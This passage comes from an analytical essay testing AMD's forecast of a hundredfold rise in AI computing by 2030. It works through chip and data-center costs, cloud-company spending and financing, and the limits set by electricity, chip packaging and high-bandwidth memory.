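The argument works only if use responds strongly enough to price. When the price of tokens falls by 10%, use has to rise by just over 11% for total spending to stay the same. Exponential View estimates that use rises by 12 to 18%, which would increase spending by 1 to 6%.

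Suppose Patel's 60-fold saving came entirely from needing less computing per task, customers received all of it as lower prices, and they kept responding to price cuts as Exponential View estimates. Inference computing would then grow by between 1.4-fold and 10-fold a year. Su's forecast implies 2.5-fold annual growth, which would require use to rise by about 14% for every 10% cut in price. This is a rough illustration, since nobody knows whether an estimate for small price cuts holds for enormous ones. But a difference of two or three percentage points in how much use rises with each 10% cut could determine whether the world needs a hundred times more computing.

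Usage may also respond less to price than Exponential View estimates. Token prices fell while models improved and millions of people started using them, so some of the extra use would have come at the old prices. Patel's argument doesn't depend on price. He thinks computing will always be scarce because each new model can do more kinds of useful work, and this range grows faster than the supply of chips. The scramble for chips in early 2026 supports him, because it came after years of rapid efficiency gains. The lower rental prices in November, some of which his own firm reported, count against his claim that scarcity will be permanent.

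Greater efficiency reduces the need for chips when people already have as much AI as they want, or when their budgets are fixed and they switch to smaller models. It also doesn't increase use when the seller keeps the savings, or when the main expense is something other than computing, such as the time people spend checking AI's work.

Chat may be close to the first of these limits, because a person can read only so many answers a day. Agents are much further from it. Exponential View estimates that an agent task uses 1,200 times as much computing as a chat, so if one chat in a thousand became an agent task, total computing would more than double.

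## What ten yottaflops would cost

AMD publishes no list price for the MI455X, so the "tens of thousands of dollars" that Su gave Fox Business is the closest thing to an official figure. Outside estimates are consistent with it but vary widely, from $3 million to $5.5 million for a whole Helios rack. At 10 yottaflops, that difference comes to several trillion dollars.

### Chip and rack prices

In July 2025 Zuhair, of the technology site Wccftech, reported an HSBC analyst's view that AMD was raising the price of its previous-generation chip, the MI350, from $15,000 to $25,000. The available estimates for the MI455X cover only the complete rack. TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* put the rack at $3 million in late 2025 without explaining the figure. Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* gives $5 million to $5.5 million, citing an unnamed industry source.

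Nvidia's prices are better documented. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs large cloud companies about $7.8 million, nearly twice as much as a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The 72 Rubin chips, at $55,000 each, make up about half of that. Memory accounts for another quarter, mostly because the rack's ordinary processors and storage need a lot of it and memory prices have soared. A cloud company that bought the memory modules itself would pay about $6.7 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *Not Just Memory, Nearly All Components Are Seeing Price Hikes* (2026).

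These proportions give a rough price for the MI455X. If AI chips make up half the cost of a $5 million to $5.5 million Helios rack, each chip costs $35,000 to $39,000. TechRadar's lower figure dates from before most of the rise in memory prices, so the GB300 rack's chip share of about three-quarters fits it better and gives about $32,000 per chip.

| Product | Estimated price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
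| AMD MI350 | $25,000 | HSBC analyst, 2025 |
| AMD MI455X | $32,000 to $39,000 | Inferred from rack estimates |
| Nvidia GB300 chip | About $42,000 | Implied by Epoch AI's sales data |
| Nvidia Rubin chip | $55,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| AMD Helios rack | $3 million to $5.5 million | TechRadar and Digital Citizen |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | About $4 million | Morgan Stanley |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | $6.7 million to $7.8 million | Morgan Stanley |

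Digital Citizen also says that Helios costs about 40% more than Nvidia's Rubin system. This is probably wrong, because it assumes that the Nvidia rack costs $3.5 million to $4 million, which is close to Morgan Stanley's figure for the older GB300. Compared with a $7.8 million Rubin rack, Helios would be about a third cheaper.

Parts account for only a small share of a chip's price. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives a parts cost of $38,902 for a board with two Rubin chips and one ordinary processor, and half of that is the processor's memory. The other parts cost about $19,500, while Nvidia would charge $115,000 for the three chips at Morgan Stanley's prices. The memory figures don't quite add up, but correcting them would still leave the parts at about a fifth of the price. The rest covers chip design, software and Nvidia's profit. The most expensive part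 of an AI chip is usually the fast memory packaged with it, which made up 63% of component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The buyer would also need a data center to house the racks. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment. A newer Epoch AI model gives $38 billion, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said up to $50 billion, according to The Information. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Bernstein, attributes close to a third of the total to mechanical and electrical systems. On these figures, AI chips account for between a third and a half of the investment.

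Running costs are small by comparison. Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71% of their rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for a one-gigawatt site would then cost about $590 million a year, less than 2% of what the site cost to build.

### The bill at today's prices

The 248 million MI455X chips needed for 10 yottaflops at 4 bits would cost about $7.4 trillion at $30,000 each, a round number slightly below the estimates above. Each extra $5,000 per chip would add $1.2 trillion. Complete Helios racks at $5 million to $5.5 million each would cost $17 trillion to $19 trillion. If buildings and power equipment add the same proportion as in Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, the total would be $25 trillion to $28 trillion, or about a quarter of the world's annual output.

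Nobody will pay that, because companies will buy most of the chips near the end of the decade, when a dollar should buy much more computing. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) gives Epoch AI's older estimate of the rate of improvement. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

The two rates measure different things. The older one appears to come from Epoch AI's comparison of leading chips at their release prices, including each chip's share of the server around it. The newer one divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, leaving out servers. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doesn't count as progress by itself. The newer rate is more relevant here because it reflects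 what companies bought, but it covers only three years, and much of the gain came when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

If the price of computing falls at the newer rate while capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the cost falls from $7.4 trillion to about $2.1 trillion. That is too low, because it implies that the world would spend only about $110 billion on AI chips in 2026. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The estimate's starting price is too low. At $30,000, an MI455X would deliver almost four times as much peak computing per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. AMD's chip may be a bargain, but most of the world's computing will come from other companies' chips.

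### The bill at market prices

A sounder method starts from the $196 billion. If the capacity sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually and a dollar buys 49% more capacity each year, spending has to grow 68% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). The table shows the results for other rates. In every row, capacity grows slightly more than the hundredfold that Su forecast.

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Yearly growth in chip spending | Chip spending in 2030 | Total, 2026 to 2030 |
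|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | $5.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| 36% | 84% | $4.1 trillion | $8.6 trillion |
| 49% | 68% | $2.6 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| 66% | 51% | $1.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

These amounts are in 2025 dollars. Companies don't adjust their accounts for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's gain is 45% a year, so reported spending would have to grow by about 72% a year.

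If chips are a third to a half of the investment, the central estimate of $6 trillion for chips implies $12 trillion to $17 trillion for complete data centers. In 2030 alone, companies would have to invest $5 trillion to $7 trillion, or around 5% of world output. Epoch AI estimated in May that all AI capital spending would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

Even the central estimate may be optimistic, because the other parts of a rack are getting more expensive. At 4 bits without sparsity, a Vera Rubin rack has 2.3 times the peak speed of a GB300 rack, but by Morgan Stanley's figures it costs nearly twice as much. A dollar spent on racks buys only about 20% more 4-bit computing than it did one generation earlier. At 8 bits, where Rubin improved more, the gain is about 80%. If memory stays expensive and a 20% gain is typical, spending would have to more than double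 every year.

### What the large cloud companies are spending

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is now growing about as fast as the forecast requires. Purchases of property and equipment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and growth has since accelerated. The table combines figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) with Microsoft's quarterly spending from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from the total.

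| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About 30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | 84% | $720 billion to $740 billion |

Fitzgerald's count leaves out Oracle, which is smaller and has different financial quarters. It also includes some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's total spending. At Alphabet, about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers.

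Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The delay limits how fast the company can spend, but does not suggest that it wants less computing. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Alphabet expects spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, which would be about 37% growth. To stay on track for a hundredfold increase, they would need to spend about $1.25 trillion.

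Financial analysts expect spending growth to stop soon after that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows large cloud companies spending $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. If all AI chip purchases followed that pattern and a dollar bought 45% more computing power each year, the world's computing capacity would grow about 32-fold from 2025 to 2030, a third of the growth Su forecast.

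Analysts have recently been much too cautious, though. Their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Long-range forecasts are also often flat because few analysts publish detailed numbers for those years. The flat forecast after 2027 is therefore weak evidence that spending will level off, but it does show that investors aren't yet counting on the growth that AMD's forecast would require.

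### AMD's market forecast

AMD has also forecast customer spending, and its forecast is too low to pay for a hundredfold increase in computing. In July 2026, Su predicted that the market for AI chips would grow 45% a year to $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to GamesBeat. That growth rate implies a market of about $218 billion in 2025, close to the $196 billion in Epoch AI's data, so the two figures seem to cover roughly the same products.

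If spending grows 45% a year and each dollar buys 49% more capacity each year, the capacity sold grows by a factor of 1.45 times 1.49, or 2.16, a year. Five years of sales growing at that rate would bring the installed total to about 58 times the 2025 level by the end of 2030. At the same growth rates, the total would reach a hundredfold only about nine months later, in the autumn of 2031.

The gap could close sooner if the market beat AMD's forecast, but the market would have to grow 64% a year and reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030. The gap could also close sooner if computing per dollar improved by 69% a year, just above the top of Epoch AI's range. Chip designers' large profit margins make this more plausible. Google's v6e chip gives two and a half times as much computing per dollar as a GB300, mainly because Google pays only the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's margin. If more buyers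 designed their own chips, or if competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, the same money would buy far more computing without any advance in technology.

Counting each chip at its fastest number format would help too, raising the 58-fold increase to about 70-fold as 4-bit chips replace older ones.

### Who pays

The large cloud companies used to pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses generated, but they are reaching the limit of that cash. Epoch AI found that the five companies' operating cash flow was growing 23% a year while their capital spending grew 70%. It projected that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the timing varied widely by company. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Microsoft's would not until 2028.

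The October results were close to this projection. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Epoch AI's trend lines had Alphabet and Meta turning negative only in 2027, though Alphabet had also paid a European fine and built up an inventory of chips for sale. Microsoft kept the four companies' combined free cash flow positive over the previous 12 months, but the total fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier.

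The companies can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit because they pay for a server at once but spread its cost over about six years in their accounts. All five remain profitable, but their further growth depends on outside money. FactSet (2026) describes the five turning to borrowing, share sales and leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. The investment firm PIMCO counts $822 billion of future lease payments that the large cloud companies have promised but not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion in February. Alphabet alone has $924 billion in purchase commitments.

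Commitments this large make a sudden stop in construction less likely, because the companies owe much of the money whether or not they still want the capacity. For the same reason, a fall in demand would hurt them more.

AI developers have far less cash than the cloud companies, so their suppliers help them borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers for Anthropic. Lenders arranged most of it before Anthropic's revenue soared in 2026. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%.

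Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. The unprotected loans support this, since investors accepted the risk of lending to Anthropic directly for a few extra percentage points of interest. The backers say the arrangement could finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips would cost about $700 billion. But this evidence comes from one developer with exceptionally fast-growing sales. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital as the main bottleneck. Both views can be right, because a company without backing from a firm like Broadcom or Google pays much more to borrow.

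AMD helped finance its largest AI customer with its own shares. In October 2025, it gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets ending at $600. At that price, the full award would be worth $96 billion. Six gigawatts of computing hardware would cost about $180 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure, so OpenAI could in principle pay for about half of it by selling the shares.

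The award costs AMD no cash, and OpenAI gets nothing for chips it doesn't install. Existing shareholders, however, end up owning a smaller part of the company. The deal also makes OpenAI's order weaker evidence of demand, because a customer who gets much of the price back may buy more than it otherwise would. When a journalist asked in July why AMD's newer deal with Anthropic, for up to two gigawatts, had a different structure, Su said only that "every deal is different". She added that demand for Helios was above AMD's original expectations. It would be a good sign for AMD's forecast if the company no longer had to give away shares to win large orders.

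### The bubble argument

People who call the AI boom a bubble argue that the industry is spending far more than its customers will ever pay back. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a commentary from early 2026 that makes this case, estimates that direct AI revenue covers about 15% of AI capital spending. It also cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending, compared with actual revenue of $50 billion to $100 billion.

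A data center earns money for years, so comparing one year's revenue with one year's capital spending overstates the gap. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of data center capacity that costs $38 billion to build costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including a return for investors. At that ratio, the $1.2 trillion that large cloud companies are spending in 2025 and 2026 requires about $270 billion a year in revenue. Exponential View estimates that generative AI revenue in 2026 will be about $175 billion, roughly two-thirds of that amount. The present shortfall is probably smaller, because some of the new data centers aren't running yet and some serve ordinary cloud customers.

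The cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If servers lasted only three years, Epoch AI's model would cost about $13 billion a year, which would raise the required revenue to about $410 billion. Critics expect rapid progress to make today's chips worthless early. H100 rents rose in early 2026, more than three years after the chip's release, which is good evidence against that view, though the rise came during a shortage.

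A hundredfold increase would be much harder to justify than what companies have built so far. Data centers costing $12 trillion to $17 trillion would need roughly $2.7 trillion to $3.8 trillion a year in revenue. To reach that by 2030, revenue would have to about double every year from $175 billion in 2026. Anthropic has grown faster than that, but OpenAI's recent slowdown shows that even a leading developer can't rely on such growth.

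Another worry is that a few companies are supplying, financing and buying from one another. If Anthropic couldn't pay its leases, Broadcom would both lose a customer and have to cover the lenders' losses. Much of the growth also depends on two buyers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both need investors or lenders to sustain that growth.

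Shareholders have started to react to the spending. Chittum reports that Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value the day after its October results, its worst trading day ever, and Amazon fell about 7%. Both companies also had other problems, with search growing more slowly at Alphabet and advertising disappointing at Amazon. Microsoft's shares rose after its cloud revenue grew 48%. Investors still seem willing to pay for data centers that bring in sales quickly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan," and said the cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

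Su told reporters at CES that AI isn't a bubble. She gave a fuller reply at the July press session, where she pointed to her largest customers' long-range plans and said that AMD already knew which data centers the first Helios racks would go into. This is a good answer to the fear that chips will sit in warehouses, but chips can be in full use and still never earn back their cost. The customers Su named, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, are all still spending more on AI than it earns them. Meta told investors in October that its Muse models are very expensive to run and will become profitable only once it has cut that cost and built up their revenue.

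## Whether electricity, factories and memory allow it

Even with enough money, the buildout depends on how many chips can be manufactured and how much electricity can be delivered. To test whether a scarce input limits a target, engineers divide the target by the yield from one unit of that input, then compare the result with how much suppliers can build in time. For electricity, dividing the target in FLOP/s by the yield in FLOP/s per watt gives the number of watts needed. The main weakness of this calculation is that the yield will change over five years.

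Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses the same method in reverse, multiplying the power available by the efficiency of the hardware. Sharma assumes about 10^12 operations per joule for real work, so ten yottaflops of real work would take 10 terawatts, half the energy humanity uses. AMD's totals almost certainly add up peak speeds, which need far less power. Sharma concludes that physical capacity isn't what limits machine computing, but this conclusion is based on all energy, including motor fuel, and leaves out the time it takes to build power plants and lines.

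### The gigawatt estimate

Running every AI chip that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is close to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover other server parts, networking and cooling. Its chip sales database uses a rougher multiplier of 2, which would give a total of 24 gigawatts.

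Capacity has grown since. Epoch AI now tracks 99 large sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. The 86 sites it tracked in September held 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites hold about half, the world total, including overheads, is around 40 gigawatts.

AI hardware does about 40% more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's data on the largest single sites imply a similar yearly gain of 43%, since the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since mid-2024 and the record for power every 10 months.

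A 40% yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 5.4 over five years, so a hundredfold rise in computing would take about 19 times as much power, or 560 gigawatts. Power would have to grow 79% a year, and the final year alone would add almost 250 gigawatts. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

The 40% could be too high. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Nvidia's gain from the B200 to the newer Rubin chip was also less than 40% a year, at between 25% and 70% over two years. For sparse 4-bit work, the B200 has a peak of 20 petaflops and a rated power of one kilowatt, or 20 teraflops per watt, compared with about 25 for Rubin. At dense speeds, the figures are 10 for the B200 and about 17 for Rubin. Sharma argues that Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 because its rated power roughly doubled,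 but mistakenly credits the B200 with 40 teraflops per watt for sparse 4-bit work.

### The estimate from a Helios rack

A second estimate comes from AMD's specifications. The cooling system of a Helios rack has to remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the rack's maximum power draw is also roughly 245 kilowatts. The 3.4 million racks needed for 10 yottaflops at 4 bits would draw about 845 gigawatts. To convert equipment power to the power of a whole site, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Those multipliers bring the total to between 1,000 and 1,200 gigawatts.

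The Helios estimate is about twice the trend estimate because it assumes no technical progress after 2026, while the trend estimate assumes five years of it. If new racks match Helios in 2026 and improve by 40% a year after that, the total falls to about 400 gigawatts, since companies would install most of the capacity in the last two years. This is lower than the trend estimate mainly because a new rack running at 4 bits is already much more energy-efficient than the average chip in use.

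AMD is aiming for faster progress. In June 2025 it set a goal of making its rack-scale AI systems 20 times as energy-efficient by 2030 as in 2024, or about 65% better each year. If the whole industry's hardware improved at that rate from 2025, a hundredfold rise in computing would need only about 250 gigawatts. But the goal covers only AMD's systems, and AMD measures it with an index that combines delivered flops with memory and network speed, so meeting it wouldn't necessarily mean 20 times the peak flops per watt.

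| Assumption | Power needed (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| Hundredfold growth, efficiency up 65% a year | 250 |
| Helios racks in 2026, later racks 40% better each year | 370 to 430 |
| Hundredfold growth, efficiency up 40% a year | 560 |
| Hundredfold growth, efficiency up 29% a year | 830 |
| Helios racks only, with no improvement | 1,000 to 1,200 |

All of these estimates are based on AMD's starting point of 100 zettaflops or on 4-bit precision. Going from Epoch AI's 40 zettaflops to 10 yottaflops at 8-bit precision would be a 250-fold increase and would require about 1,400 gigawatts at the 40% rate.

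### Forecasts of electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects much less. In its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that electricity use by all data centers will double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. It expects use by AI data centers to triple, reaching about half of the 950 terawatt-hours, as Our World in Data notes. That is an average draw of 54 gigawatts. If 560 gigawatts of AI data centers ran at 71% of capacity, as Epoch AI assumes for servers, they would use about 3,500 terawatt-hours a year, or 11% of the world's electricity.

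The research firm Gartner similarly expects AI servers to use 31% of data center electricity in 2026 and close to half by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

American forecasts are higher. AI data centers in the US could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if present trends continue (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). 451 Research, part of S&P Global, expects all US data centers to draw 134 gigawatts from the grid in 2030, up from about 62 in 2025. The Electric Power Research Institute expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity generation by then (both cited in Quartz, 2026).

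The last column of the table shows how much AI computing each forecast would support if efficiency improved by 40% a year. For the US forecasts, it assumes 72% of AI computing continues to go to the US, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2022. It also assumes AI accounts for all the growth 451 Research expects.

| Forecast for 2030 | Level | AI computing relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, AI data centers worldwide | 3 times the electricity of 2025 | 16 times |
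| 451 Research, all US data centers | 134 gigawatts | 23 times |
| Ostrovsky, US AI data centers | 100 gigawatts | 25 times |

These forecasts would support a sixth to a quarter of the computing growth that Su called for. Even if efficiency improved at AMD's target rate, they would support only 36 to 56 times the computing of 2025.

Forecasters may be too cautious. The Electric Power Research Institute's range is 60% higher than the one it published in 2024. The IEA found through satellite tracking that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which is faster than a hundredfold rise requires. But electricity use by AI data centers grew only 50% in 2025, and fast growth gets harder to sustain as the yearly additions get larger.

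### Grid connections and on-site power

The IEA kept its forecast for 2030 close to the previous year's, despite booming investment, because of equipment shortages and slow grid connections. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale of two to six years. In its 2025 report on AI, the agency said a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A line that takes four years would have to start now to open by December 2030, a month before AMD's deadline.

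Announced projects are a poor guide to what companies will finish. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that only about 25% of the power planned for data centers above 100 megawatts will be in active use. The institute expects half of the proposals to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned capacity. This calculation seems to leave out the power used by sites that only partly fill, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of more than 9 planned by 2029.

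Developers can avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, mostly in the US. A site without a grid connection must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025, so the IEA doubts that on-site power is always faster.

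Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity, which exists because utilities build for a few hours of peak demand each year. Ostrovsky writes that data centers could free up 76 gigawatts in the US by cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. But operators would have to pause expensive chips at short notice, and the fact that they aren't already doing this suggests it isn't easy.

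Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably meet the demand, because electricity costs little compared with chips, and companies that can afford the chips can pay extra for power. This argument is convincing for 100 gigawatts, which on-site gas and flexible operation could almost supply together, but much less so for the 400 gigawatts that would be the US share of 560 gigawatts. High prices encourage suppliers to build more turbines and transformers, but the factories that make them take years to expand.

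### Chip factories and packaging

Nearly all leading AI chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them on round slices of silicon called wafers. TSMC first makes the logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. It then mounts them beside stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS packaging. An MI455X has eight logic dies made with TSMC's newest process, four supporting dies made with the previous one and 12 memory stacks, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. It is the largest chip yet to use this kind of packaging.

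TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates. These are 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A package with 12 memory stacks covers about 4,700 square millimeters, so roughly ten fit on a wafer. The 248 million MI455X chips needed for 10 yottaflops would then take 25 million packaging wafers. At its late-2025 rate, TSMC would need about 30 years to process them.

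With better chips, the problem looks manageable. If each year's chips are 50% faster than the previous year's, 68 million are enough, and they would take about 7 million wafers if they stayed the same size. TSMC could process twice that many wafers in five years if its capacity, which almost doubled in 2025, grew 50% a year. But faster chips will probably be larger and need more wafers, which would reduce this margin.

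Logic wafers are harder to assess. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most of the rest of that production went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, so AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding other buyers, without waiting for new factories.

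That reserve isn't large enough for a hundredfold rise. The designers' 12% was about 400,000 wafers, which produced chips equal to roughly 13 million H100s. On the trend that leads to a hundredfold rise, companies would add 1.3 billion H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if each wafer provided 40% more computing power every year, making those chips would take about 7.5 million wafers, more than twice the world's advanced production in 2025. If the yearly gain were 20%, it would take 16 million.

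The computing power a wafer provides also depends on number format. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, 70% more than its predecessor, according to Su's keynote. Its peak throughput per transistor is 2.4 times its predecessor's for 4-bit numbers but less than 20% higher for 16-bit numbers.

In January 2026, TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. It has also raised its planned US investment to $165 billion, but eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* points out that this won't quickly replace Taiwan's role. New factories usually take years to build, and each needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Production adds more delay, since a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after TSMC makes its logic dies.

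### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of ordinary memory dies stacked and wired vertically. Each stack in the newest version, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections to the processor, twice as many as the previous version. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make nearly all HBM. The 12 stacks in an MI455X hold 432 gigabytes in total, and a Helios rack holds 31 terabytes.

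At 432 gigabytes each, 248 million chips would need 107 exabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM available for chips sold in 2025 was worth about $31.6 billion, which is 2 to 3 exabytes at an assumed price of $10 to $15 per gigabyte. At that rate, supplying 107 exabytes would take 35 to 50 years. If 68 million faster chips with the same memory were enough, they would need 29 exabytes, or about ten years' supply.

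Memory became the main constraint on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four American designers' share of HBM rose sharply early that year, partly because new US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, so their own demand grew more slowly than the rise suggests. But by the second half of the year the designers were using nearly all the world's HBM, and all three makers have since effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including machines from ASML.

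A Micron executive called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. It also affects phones, cars and game consoles, because the same companies supply their memory. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's memory costs had risen 485%, though its newer racks also contain more memory. Epoch AI and the IEA expect the shortage to last through 2027.

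Memory makers are building more factories. Around the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start a new line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. Micron also forecast that yearly HBM sales would grow from $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Sales would nearly triple, while new computing capacity would have to grow almost 16-fold over the same three years to stay on course for a hundredfold rise. If HBM prices stayed level, each unit of computing would come with less than a fifth as much memory. The shortage has probably made Micron's forecast too low in dollars, but sales growth that comes from higher prices doesn't increase the amount of memory supplied.

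### Which limit binds first

Memory is the tightest limit now and will probably remain so through 2027, but computing capacity has still grown at about the rate Su forecast. The packaging shortage of late 2024 eased within about a year as TSMC expanded, and the memory shortage should ease too once the new factories open.

Logic wafers are likely to be the next problem. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) already listed TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers among the shortages, along with memory and data centers. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the same process. AI companies can ease this shortage for a while by outbidding phone and computer makers for wafers.

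Electricity will probably be the hardest limit in 2029 and 2030, when most of the construction for a hundredfold rise would have to happen. Chip designers can work around a lack of memory, and chip buyers can bid for wafers, but a data center can't run without power. The forecasts also fall furthest short on electricity, at about a quarter or less of what is needed.

Lower-precision arithmetic could in theory loosen all three limits, because it raises peak speed without extra power and reduces the memory a model needs. If switching from 8-bit to 4-bit speeds accounted for a factor of two in a hundredfold rise, the power needed would fall from 560 gigawatts to about 280. But AMD's 2025 figure seems to include 4-bit speeds already, and Epoch AI says there is little or no room left to reduce precision further.

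Chip designers can also raise the total by adding arithmetic units faster than memory. The MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 29 for each petaflop of 4-bit speed, while the MI455X has only 11 gigabytes per petaflop. Reducing that ratio further would make ten yottaflops easier to build, but long-running agents depend heavily on memory, so many of the added arithmetic units would sit idle while the chips served them.

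## How earlier forecasts and AMD's own revisions turned out

Su's earlier forecasts about AI have mostly turned out too low, although limits on electricity and chip supply make a hundredfold rise look too ambitious. Since June 2023 she has repeatedly estimated the addressable market for AI chips, which is the total yearly sales open to all sellers. These estimates are in dollars, so they are better evidence of how well she judges demand than of how well she forecasts flops.

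### The market forecasts since 2023

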